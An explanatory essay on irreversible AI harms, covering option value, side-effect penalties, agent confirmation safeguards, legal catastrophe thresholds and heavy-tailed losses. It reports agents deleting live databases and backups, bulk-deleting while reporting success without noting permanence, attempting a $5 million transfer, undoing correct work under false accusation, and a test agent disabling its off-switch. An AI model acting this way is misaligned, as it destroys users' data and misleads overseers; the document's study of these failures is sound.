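The Replit agent's deletion of a live database was reversible only because a stored copy existed. Damage is irreversible if nobody can undo it with any realistic amount of money or effort within the time that matters, so irreversibility depends on the circumstances as well as the act.

### Cost, time and possibility

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats irreversibility largely as a matter of degree. With enough money and time, people can often restore developed land or even a lost forest, so the useful question is usually how much the repair would cost. Some harms, though, can't be repaired at any price. Death is the plainest case, because the money a court awards to the family doesn't bring the person back.

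A deleted database can be easy or nearly impossible to recover, depending on its backups. With a recent backup, an engineer may restore it in an hour and lose only the last few entries, but without one the company has to rebuild it from emails and paper records, if they exist. The backup also has to be stored where the agent can't delete it. In April 2026 a coding agent destroyed both the live database and the backups of the company PocketOS, according to *The Nine-Second Database Deletion* (2026).

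The damage from leaked personal data is only partly reversible. Nobody can find every copy or make a thief forget it, but some of it can be made useless. For example, a bank can replace a stolen card number within days. A stolen medical history can't be replaced, because it stays true for life.

Whether an outbreak can be reversed depends on how far the pathogen has spread. Health services can stop a small outbreak by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, as they did with SARS in 2003. Once a disease is established around the world, eradicating it can take decades. The World Health Organization began its campaign against smallpox in 1959 and declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and no other human disease has been eradicated since. Even when an outbreak can be ended, the deaths it has caused are irreversible.

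### Large losses that people can repair

Severity and irreversibility are easy to confuse because the most frightening events have both. On 6 May 2010, automated trading worsened a crash in which US shares lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss that afternoon, and the exchanges cancelled trades made at the most extreme prices. A single death causes a far smaller financial loss but cannot be reversed.

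Some permanent losses are minor. Sunstein's example is a wisdom tooth, which does not grow back and which few people miss. On this view, irreversibility makes an already serious harm worse. A loss of money can also lead to losses that money won't repair. For example, someone who gets their savings back after five years may have gone without medical treatment in the meantime.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

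A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in files. If a company keeps the files and lets people use the model over the internet, it can withdraw the model from everyone at once. If it publishes the files, it can later change the licence and ask hosting sites to take them down, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. Each copy works as well as the original and can be copied again. Releasing a corrected version doesn't help much, because anyone who wants the old one can keep it. The company also can't recall the weights if a thief steals them and passes them on.

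The free hacking tool in the FBI's December warning kept spreading after its hosting site removed it. Model weights spread somewhat more slowly because they are much bigger files and need expensive computers to run, but people can still make a great many copies of a popular open-weight model within days.

Publication is irreversible, but it may never lead to harm. If the model has no dangerous ability, the permanence does no harm. It can even be useful, because a hospital that builds software on a downloaded model knows that the developer can't withdraw it. But people may discover a dangerous ability months after publication, or add one by training the model further. The developer therefore has to decide whether to publish before most of the relevant information exists.

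### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists studied this kind of decision long before anyone published model weights. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers development that destroys a natural area. Sunstein retells its example of a redwood forest that the authorities can either keep for recreation or open to logging. If they keep the forest, they can still log it next year, but they cannot undo logging, even if they learn that the forest was worth more standing. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should therefore subtract the value of the lost choice from the expected benefit of logging.

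In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) reached a similar result by studying a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often. This holds even for risk-neutral planners, who have no special fear of large losses.

A developer's decision about releasing a model works the same way. In this made-up example, releasing the model brings a gain of 10 now, and everyone learns later whether the model is good or bad. There is a 90% chance that it is good, which brings a further gain of 20, and a 10% chance that it is bad, which brings a loss of 200.

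| Choice | Now | If good (90%) | If bad (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with no way back | 10 | 20 | −200 | 10 + 18 − 20 = 8 |
| Wait, then release only if good | 0 | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Release, and withdraw before the loss if bad | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 + 18 = 28 |

Henry's mistaken planner would average the later outcomes, getting 18 − 20 = −2, add the 10 available now, and release the model because the total, 8, is more than 0. But waiting for the news is worth 18. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Here it is the full 18, because if no news were coming, a developer who waited would face an average later outcome of −2, never release the model, and end up with 0.

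The best choice is to release a model that the developer can withdraw. This is the economic case for running a model on the company's own machines, at least at first. The case depends heavily on the developer withdrawing the model before the loss occurs. If half the damage has happened by the time the developer acts, the value falls from 28 to 18, and releasing is no better than waiting.

Irreversibility makes waiting more valuable, but waiting is not always the better choice. It gives up a certain 10 to avoid an expected loss of 20, so a developer who could gain more than 20 by releasing the model now should do so, even if the release cannot be reversed. The same is true if the chance of a bad outcome is below 5%, because the expected loss is then less than the 10 given up by waiting.

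It also assumes that the information will arrive even without a release. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher meant information that arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. But people learn much of what they know about an AI model by using it. If release were the only way to learn, waiting would be worth nothing and the irreversible release would still be worth 8. A small trial could be much better than either. If a tenth of the users produce a tenth of the immediate gain and a tenth of the possible loss, and still reveal whether the model is good, the trial is worth 1 + 18 − 2 = 17. A developer can run such a trial if it keeps the model on its own machines. It can hardly limit published weights to a tenth of the users, since any of them can give the files to the rest.

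Arrow and Fisher's result is more secure for an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to publish a file, than for a choice about how much to commit. For choices of amount, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised, but that it can fail when people are very reluctant to move consumption from one period to another.

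### Delay can be permanent too

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turns the economic argument into a rule for governments, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When regulators face an irreversible harm and don't know how large or likely it is, they should secure an "option" to prevent it later, whether by spending money, delaying, taking a smaller first step or adding a safeguard. Sunstein adds a separate principle for catastrophes, under which regulators take special precautions against the worst case. A harm can be permanent without being catastrophic, so the two principles don't always apply together. Whether governments should adopt such principles is part of a wider dispute over precaution.

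Sunstein accepts the objection that every choice is irreversible. If someone plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the afternoon is gone. But he argues that people who worry about irreversible harm have one of two narrower ideas in mind. One is the loss of flexibility that Arrow and Fisher described. The other is the loss of something unique, such as a species, that people do not value in the way they value money. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) applies both ideas to medicine and public health.

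A harder objection is that precautions can themselves do permanent damage. Sunstein's example is a country that burns less fossil fuel to limit climate change and builds nuclear power stations instead, which carry their own risk of lasting harm. The money spent on new equipment also can't be recovered, whatever scientists learn later. Uncertainty and irreversibility together can therefore be a reason to act early or to hold back, depending on what could be lost in each case.

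Delaying the use of an AI system may cause permanent harm, including deaths. If a medical system would save 100 lives a year, testing it for an extra year means that 100 people die whom it would have saved, and their deaths are as irreversible as any a faulty system would cause. If Waymo's robotaxis are as much safer than human drivers as the company's figures suggest, keeping them off the road until nobody doubted their safety would have left some people permanently injured.

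This objection shows that caution isn't automatically the reversible choice, but it doesn't undermine the calculation, which already treats the 10 that the developer gives up by waiting as a permanent loss. Waiting does better in the example because it leaves the developer able to choose either option later, not because its losses are temporary. If both the 10 and the 200 stood for lives, the arithmetic would be the same. Sunstein's idea of uniqueness helps less here, because the people on both sides are unique.

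### Penalties for changing the world

Before language models could use computers, researchers tried to build caution about irreversible effects into an agent's goals. They worked mainly with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room quickly may forget to penalize it for breaking a vase in its path, and nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone. A general penalty for changing its surroundings might cover what the designer forgot.

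Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward as:

total reward = task reward − β × distance from a baseline

The number β sets how much the penalty counts. It should be large enough that the robot walks around the vase, but small enough that a robot told to make an omelette will still break eggs.

The baseline, the state with which the agent compares the world, was hard to choose. If it is the starting state, the agent tries to stop changes it did not cause. In one simulation, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and the agent took it off the belt so that nobody could eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would have been without the agent, the agent may undo its own work. One agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back so that it would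 break, as it would have without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, and following the effects of both forward in time.

They also had to measure the distance. A simple measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, but it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead asks how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach, or made slower to reach:

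distance = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R is 1 for the agent's current state, lower for states that take more steps to reach, and 0 for states it can never reach. In a puzzle where the shortest route left a box permanently stuck in a corner, agents with the simple measure took that route, while agents with relative reachability took a longer one that kept the box movable.

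Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals:

penalty = sum over other goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve goal i from then on. Breaking a factory's machine would lower Qᵢ for every goal that needs the machine, including whatever the designers really wanted. The other goals could be random, and as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour.

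Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. It gave the best outcome in all five, compared with three for relative reachability in its original form and two for an ordinary agent. In one world, the agent could disable its off-switch but left it alone, because the method penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, and avoiding being switched off is a large gain. That agent had a perfect model of its world. A version that had to learn by trial and error still disabled the switch at normal settings.

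### Why the penalties stayed in small worlds

Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states. A world with a million states has a trillion pairs, and a real office has far more than a million states. Attainable utility preservation needs less computation, and later work applied it to more complex simulations. However, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) identifies problems that faster computers would not solve.

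Doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for an agent driving on a motorway, because a car that nobody steers will crash. In a world where small causes have large effects, almost any action changes almost everything, so a strong penalty for causing change stops the agent from acting, and a weak one fails to prevent real damage. Armstrong and Levinstein, whose earlier work Lindner and colleagues discuss, noted that the range of useful penalty weights may be very small. A designer who starts with a strong penalty and lowers it step by step could go directly from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

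The most basic problem with a penalty on change is that it does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that makes a little poison over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. To prevent this, the designer has to specify which changes matter, which is the work the penalty was meant to avoid.

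Language models have made it easier to build agents that can recognise harm, because the models learn from their training text that poison is dangerous and that people usually want to keep their files. It is still uncertain whether an agent that can recognise an irreversible action will stop before taking it.

### What agents do before they act

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) explains why irreversible damage is a greater concern with agents than with chatbots. A user can read a chatbot's wrong answer and ignore it, but an agent's wrong action has already changed something. A wrong action early in a long task can also limit which corrections are possible later.

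The usual precaution is to ask a person before an AI agent does something irreversible. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that sorts actions in advance. It treats file uploads as always irreversible, so the user has to approve them, and lets the agent scroll down a page without approval because scrolling is never irreversible. Some button clicks are irreversible and others aren't, so a separate language model decides whether to ask the user.

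Developers also train models to be careful. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI warns that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can hide a dangerous deletion. OwnYourAI reproduces the results of OpenAI's test of avoiding destructive actions, on which GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88. The improvement is large, but 0.88 is not good enough for an agent that handles the only copy of something.

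Other tests have found agents that go ahead without asking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task that began with archiving a limited set of items and escalated to deleting in bulk. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the deletion and reported success without mentioning that it was permanent. In another case, an agent tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the account held too little money. A test that measured only damage would have counted this as safe. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often agents behave this way.

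*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on tasks that included ambiguous requests, such as a cancellation that could apply to more than one record. In 63% of the runs in which Qwen3.5-27B went ahead after seeing a page with another match, it told the user about that match in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through. The researchers also gave 13 agents a reversible version of some tasks. Four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often on the reversible version in one set-up, and three did so by 29 to 38 points in another. Those agents were evidently more careful when they couldn't undo the action, while reversibility seems to have affected the others much less.

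An agent that remembers earlier conversations can also apply a permission more broadly than the user intended. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent to delete a file created that morning. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to just do it. The agent saved a note that this user wanted no confirmation "even for irreversible actions", which the user had never said. An agent without the note behaved unsafely in none of ten runs on a later request to remove a step that protected a company's storage settings.

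Software can block an action regardless of how cautious the agent is. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested this with agents that had done a job correctly and were then falsely accused of an error. Without safeguards, they damaged or reversed correct work at a rate of 41.9%. A gate that blocked destructive commands until the agent cited evidence, or a user confirmed a second time, cut the rate to 11.9%. An unenforced written rule that demanded evidence did almost as well, at 13.2%. The results combine only two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, so other agents may not follow a written rule as readily. The PocketOS agent guessed despite a written rule against guessing.

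The setting an agent works in can matter as much as its training. After users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files and a live database, *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) found that every reported case involved an agent with full access to the user's computer. None had happened inside a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach, or with approval switched on. Nobody has published how many people used each setting, so the deletion rates can't be compared. But an agent can't delete a file it has no permission to change, whatever it has concluded about the user's wishes.

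## What counts as severe, and why the largest events dominate the total

Treating severe AI harms differently from everyday ones requires a threshold for what counts as severe. Lawmakers and companies have set that threshold anywhere from one death to thousands.

### Where laws and companies draw the line

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and uses the term "catastrophic risk". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

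- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as loss of property.

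Lawmakers changed the definition several times. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, set the threshold at more than 100 people. By September 2025 lawmakers had widened the definition by lowering the threshold to 50. They also narrowed it with exclusions for public information, federal activity and share values, which the same committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists among changes made to address opponents' concerns.

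New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set its threshold at 100 or more victims or at least $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* reports that the governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The definition and exclusions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now match California's. The amendment lowered the number of victims but, according to Cooley, also required that the harm come from a single incident. The new definition therefore covers some smaller disasters but may exclude some larger harms spread over several incidents.

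| Definition | People | Money | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Yes |
| New York, original "critical harm" | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Not specified |
| New York, amended "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Yes |
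| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | Not specified |
| EU, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property, with no fixed sum | Each incident counts separately |

OpenAI uses different thresholds in two documents. The definition of "severe harm" in the table comes from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The company says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026 to show how the company meets its legal duties, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would be far above that threshold but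 would not count as severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework*.

The higher line may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level based on what it can do, regardless of how many people it has harmed.

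The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for a "serious incident". Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, one death is enough if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. Serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment also qualifies, as does a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is serious and irreversible. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples of irreversible disruption, such as a destroyed power substation that would take years to replace or patient records that nobody can reconstruct. The 2015 power cut in Ukraine lasted only hours, so it probably would not have met this test even if an AI system had caused it.

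The Act also uses the term "systemic risk" for the most advanced general-purpose models. It means a risk that comes from their advanced capabilities and could spread widely, with a large effect on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is broader than Bengio and colleagues' because it can include a biological attack as well as gradual effects on society. It sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses.

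### Hard cases

Suppose 1,000 people die over three years, each at home, and a chatbot contributed to every death. The total is 20 times California's threshold of 50 deaths, but the deaths would be hard to describe as a single incident, and encouraging suicide is not on the law's list. Under EU law, each death could be a serious incident if an investigator established the link, and the pattern could also be evidence of a systemic risk to public health. The total would fall short of OpenAI's threshold of "thousands".

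California's law does not define "incident", which leaves some cases open. Suppose an agent acting on its own steals $10 from each of 150 million bank accounts over a year, for a total of $1.5 billion. Theft is on the law's list, but a court would find this operation catastrophic only if it treated all the withdrawals as one incident.

Stock market losses are easier to classify. If a rogue trading agent caused a crash like the one in May 2010, none of the lost share value would count under California or New York law. The exclusion makes sense because a company worth $1 trillion loses $1 billion in value when its shares fall by 0.1%, which happens on many ordinary days. Without the exclusion, a single embarrassing news story could qualify as a catastrophe. Prices may also recover, and a buyer who gets shares cheaply gains something from the seller's loss. But the exclusion also applies to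 a lasting crash, which can cost people their pensions. OpenAI's phrase "economic damage" is broad enough to include such a crash.

Slow damage is harder to classify. Suppose a faulty AI controller at a chemical works lets a little solvent into the groundwater every day for ten years, and the clean-up costs $2 billion. Nobody could point to the day the catastrophe happened, and such a leak is probably not on California's list anyway. The EU's definition includes serious harm to the environment, and the European Commission mentions contamination and long-lasting damage as signs of it. But someone still has to decide when a leak that was minor in its first year became serious.

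Some sudden disasters with many deaths would also fall outside the California definition. If a group used a chatbot to plan a conventional bombing that killed 60 people, it would probably not count, because explosives are not among the listed weapons. A cyberattack on hospitals would not count under the cyberattack clause if people supervised the AI throughout, as they did in several of the worst break-ins that Anthropic described. A bad software update that made a fleet of robotaxis crash would probably not count either, because driving software may not be a frontier model in the legal sense and careless driving is not one of the listed crimes. The definition is best read as a list of new dangers from frontier models, with a minimum size, rather than a general measure of how bad an AI disaster is.

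### Why the laws count single incidents

According to CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, critics complain that the law's idea of catastrophe omits AI's effects on the environment, its ability to spread disinformation, and its potential to perpetuate racism and sexism. These harms can affect millions of people, but they rarely have a date or a casualty list. Similarly, if suicides among ChatGPT's users rose by 1%, the developer would have no single incident to assess.

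Other definitions cover such harm more readily. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which the European Commission quotes, includes a "series of events". The AI Act also has a category, "widespread infringement", for breaches of EU law that harm the shared interests of people in several countries. However, under the draft guidance, such a breach must also be a serious incident.

Practical arguments support the narrower approach. An incident has a time and a place, so a company can investigate it and a regulator can tell when the deadline for reporting it has passed. This is harder with a slow rise in deaths, which has no specific time or place, and people may argue for years about whether it is real. The European Commission also describes the word "serious" as a filter that keeps authorities from receiving reports they don't need to act on.

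A better argument for a single-incident definition is that when a product kills 1,000 people in separate incidents, the manufacturer and the courts can learn of the danger from the first 20 deaths, before most of the others happen, whereas a single event that kills 1,000 people gives no such warning. Product liability, recalls and medical regulation developed largely to deal with repeated harms, so a law on catastrophes can reasonably concentrate on the harms they miss. But early deaths serve as a warning only if somebody connects them, and a single-incident definition doesn't require the product's developer or the state to count them.

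### Heavy tails

How much a high threshold leaves out also depends on how losses are distributed. Losses from earthquakes and wars have heavy tails, which means a few huge events make up much of the total. Adult heights, by contrast, have a thin tail, and the tallest 1% of adults account for only slightly more than 1% of everyone's combined height.

The Pareto distribution is the standard example of a heavy tail. If m is the smallest loss included, the chance that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is:

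P(loss > x) = (m / x)^a

The tail exponent a sets how quickly large losses become rare. A low exponent means a heavier tail. When a is greater than 1, the largest fraction q of events causes this share of the total loss:

share = q^(1 − 1/a)

The formula follows because the distribution above any cut-off has the same shape as the whole, only on a larger scale. The largest fraction q of events begins at a loss of m × q^(−1/a), so the average loss among them is q^(−1/a) times the overall average. Since they make up a fraction q of all events, their share of the total loss is q × q^(−1/a), which is q^(1 − 1/a).

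| Tail exponent a | How much rarer a loss becomes when it is ten times as large | Share of total loss from the largest 1% of events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 times | 5% |
| 2 | 100 times | 10% |
| 1.4 | 25 times | 27% |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 46% |

If 1,000 incidents each cost at least $1 million and a is 3, the expected total is $1.5 billion, of which the ten largest incidents cause about $70 million. Someone who ignored those ten would still have a good picture of the problem. If a is 1.2, the expected total is $6 billion and the ten largest cause about $2.8 billion. The chance that any one incident costs more than $1 billion is one in a billion when a is 3 and about one in 4,000 when a is 1.2.

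Heavy tails also make the average of past losses a misleading guide, usually one that is too low. With a tail exponent of 1.2, the average of a long series of past losses will be below the true average about five times out of six, because most series contain fewer very large events than expected. At an exponent of 1 or less, the average of the theoretical distribution is infinite. Real losses have an upper limit, so their average is finite, but it depends almost entirely on where that limit is.

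### The curve for terrorism, and the missing curve for AI

In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch found a heavy tail in deaths from terrorist attacks worldwide since 1968. Deaths in the larger attacks followed a power law, the pattern described by the Pareto formula, with a tail exponent of about 1.4. The pattern remained when they separated attacks by type of weapon and by the economic development of the target country. An exponent of 1.4 means that, among attacks large enough to fit the curve, the deadliest tenth would cause about half the deaths.

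Clauset and Ryan Woodard later asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were too large to belong to the same pattern. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, about six times as many as the next-largest attack in the data. Clauset and Woodard estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack that large between 1968 and 2007, so it was unusual but consistent with the pattern. The range is wide partly because several mathematical curves fit the ordinary attacks about equally well but give different probabilities for extreme ones.

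Nobody has established such a curve for AI. The AI Incident Database has too few severe events, and no one can calculate an exponent from severity ratings that are only ranks. Even a curve that fits past incidents well might not fit future ones, because the systems and their uses change from year to year. Researchers can't use terrorism's exponent instead, because AI's contribution to most attacks is unknown.

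How a harm spreads gives some indication of how heavy its tail is. One robotaxi crash can kill only the people in and around a few vehicles, so crashes that happen independently should have a fairly thin tail. A fault shared by thousands of cars could produce a heavy tail if something triggered it everywhere at once. A virus infects people who infect others, and malicious software can copy itself between computers, so a small difference at the start can lead to an enormous difference in the outcome. The largest events therefore probably dominate the expected loss from engineered pandemics. For chatbots and mental health, the total may consist mostly of separate deaths, which a threshold of 50 people in one incident would miss.

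### Can the tail decide everything?

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that extreme outcomes could dominate a cost-benefit analysis of climate change. His argument is known as the dismal theorem. Nobody knows exactly how much the planet will warm when carbon dioxide doubles, and limited data cannot rule out very high values, so their probability falls only slowly as the warming gets worse. Weitzman assumed, as many economists do, that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer people are, and that this effect grows without limit as they approach having nothing. If the harm grows faster than its probability falls, the expected harm is infinite, and society should pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

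Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, a 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion, a 0.01% chance of losing $10 trillion, and so on. Each disaster adds $1 billion to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing as the analyst lists more of them. If each disaster were only five times less likely than the one a tenth of its size, each would add twice as much as the one before, and the least likely disaster on the list would add the most.

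Weitzman did not think that society should spend an infinite amount. Economists can assume a limit on the worst possible loss, but then the amount to spend depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows how to set. He concluded that economists should be much less confident in analyses based on the most likely outcomes. Climate change was his main example, but he listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes of comparable size.

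William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem produces an infinity only under special conditions. The tail must be heavy enough, and the harm must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. He found the second condition implausible because a society with such preferences would give up nearly everything it had to remove a tiny chance of extinction from, say, an asteroid, and no society behaves that way.

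Nordhaus also tested extreme assumptions in his model of the climate and the economy. The economy collapsed only if warming was very strong, the damage from it was very high, and governments failed to respond. Since governments could cut emissions as bad news came in, he saw no convincing evidence that unlikely, extreme outcomes should dominate climate policy.

His objection to infinite losses applies equally to AI. His point about governments responding depends on their having time, which they may have for a slow rise in deaths linked to chatbots but not for a pathogen that is already spreading. Weitzman's practical lesson still holds if expected losses are finite. When an estimate of expected loss depends heavily on assumptions about the worst cases, a single figure is misleading.

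### Pascal's mugging

A more general objection is that expected loss can be used to justify almost anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a short dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magical powers to reward him the next day. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false. The mugger then raises the reward until, multiplied by its tiny probability, it is worth more than the wallet, so anyone who always follows expected value has to hand it over.

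Someone could defend any restriction on AI by imagining a sufficiently terrible disaster, and someone else could oppose it by imagining that AI would save even more lives. If neither has evidence for how likely their scenario is, the argument favors whoever imagines the larger number.

One way to prevent the mugging is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but this allows people to divide a real danger into pieces that are each too small to count. If 1,000 laboratories each create a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic and each ignores it, the combined risk is about one in 1,000. Another response is to limit how much any single outcome can count, which stops the mugger from raising the offer forever. But near the limit, a disaster that kills twice as many people hardly counts as worse.

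The objection is weak for a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, since bombings, air crashes and storms have passed it many times. A small probability alone also doesn't make a risk a Pascal's mugging. Aviation regulators require that a failure likely to destroy an airliner be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can support such figures with tests of the parts and records of past flights. No comparable evidence supports a claim that AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending civilisation, and the true figure could be thousands of times higher or lower.

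## Why severe events have been rare

Most people who want to kill hundreds of others never do it, because they would also have to make an attempt, have the skill, get the means without anyone noticing, and carry out the attack successfully. Similarly, severe accidents are rare because several protections usually have to fail together.

### The chain of conditions

The chance that someone carries out a mass-casualty attack is the product of five probabilities:

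P(attack) = P(wants it) × P(tries) × P(has the skill) × P(gets the means unnoticed) × P(carries it out)

Each probability after the first applies only to cases where the earlier conditions hold. P(tries), for example, is the share of people wanting mass harm who attempt it.

Suppose someone wants mass harm, and each of the other four conditions has a 10% chance of being met. The chance of an attack is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If something doubles the chances of three of the four, the chance of an attack becomes 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,250, which is eight times as high. A researcher studying only one of those three conditions would see its chance rise from 10% to 20%, and might easily miss the change in a small trial. The same multiplication helps defenders, because halving the chances of three conditions cuts the original risk to 1 in 80,000.

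The first condition is rarely met. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* reports that only 38 of more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019 involved biological weapons. A contagious disease would damage most groups' goals, because nobody can control where it spreads and it could kill the group's own supporters. Groups that want to destroy the world or kill most people have less reason to hold back, but they are few, and fewer still have serious capabilities.

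### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Amateurs vastly outnumber well-funded organisations, but are much less likely to get through every step. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple mathematical model of biological risk to find out which group matters more. An actor has to pass N independent steps between forming the intention and causing a biological event. The chance of passing each step, s(x), depends on the actor's power x. It follows an S-shaped curve, close to 0 for weak actors and close to 1 for strong ones. Power itself follows a power law, so a great many actors have little of it and very few have a lot. The expected number of events caused by actors of a given power is therefore:

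expected events = number of actors with power x × s(x)^N

As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing each step, and ten strong actors each have an 80% chance.

| Steps | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors | Share from weak actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3% |
| 4 | 1 | 4.1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10 | 5.1 | 66% |
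| 2 | 100 | 6.4 | 94% |

With many steps, nearly all the danger comes from the ten strong actors. Removing steps helps the strong actors a little and the weak actors enormously. Using continuous curves, Sandberg and Nelson also conclude that if an event happens, a powerful actor probably caused it, but that weaker actors can quickly become the greater danger as the number of steps falls.

They also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most. If someone has a 90% chance of completing each of three steps and a 1% chance of completing a fourth, making the three easy steps certain raises the overall chance only from 0.73% to 1%. Raising the chance at the fourth step from 1% to 10% increases the overall chance tenfold, to 7.3%. Help from AI therefore matters most at the step where people usually fail.

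The model is a way of reasoning rather than a forecast. Nobody has measured how powerful would-be attackers are or how likely they are to pass each step, and the assumption that the steps are independent is doubtful.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and a clear intention to kill on a large scale. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000, according to *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011). The attack fell far short of what the cult had wanted, and its biological weapons programme failed.

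*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) traces part of the shortfall to how the cult worked. According to the findings Wittes reproduces, the leaders did most of the important work themselves, which kept the work secret but cut them off from people with skills they needed. The strict hierarchy made the programmes easy to start and fund, but it put some people who misjudged them in charge. The police were remarkably slow to act, but even occasional raids, or the expectation of one, badly disrupted the work.

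The fanaticism that made Aum Shinrikyo's members willing to commit mass murder also seems to have made them worse at preparing it. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, blame unchecked fantasies, restrictions imposed by the cult's ideology, and leaders who kept changing their minds. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, adds that a paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement.

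One cult is a small sample, and a calmer organisation might have done better, but state programmes give some support to the same conclusion. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that gathering the right information and expertise did not guarantee success.

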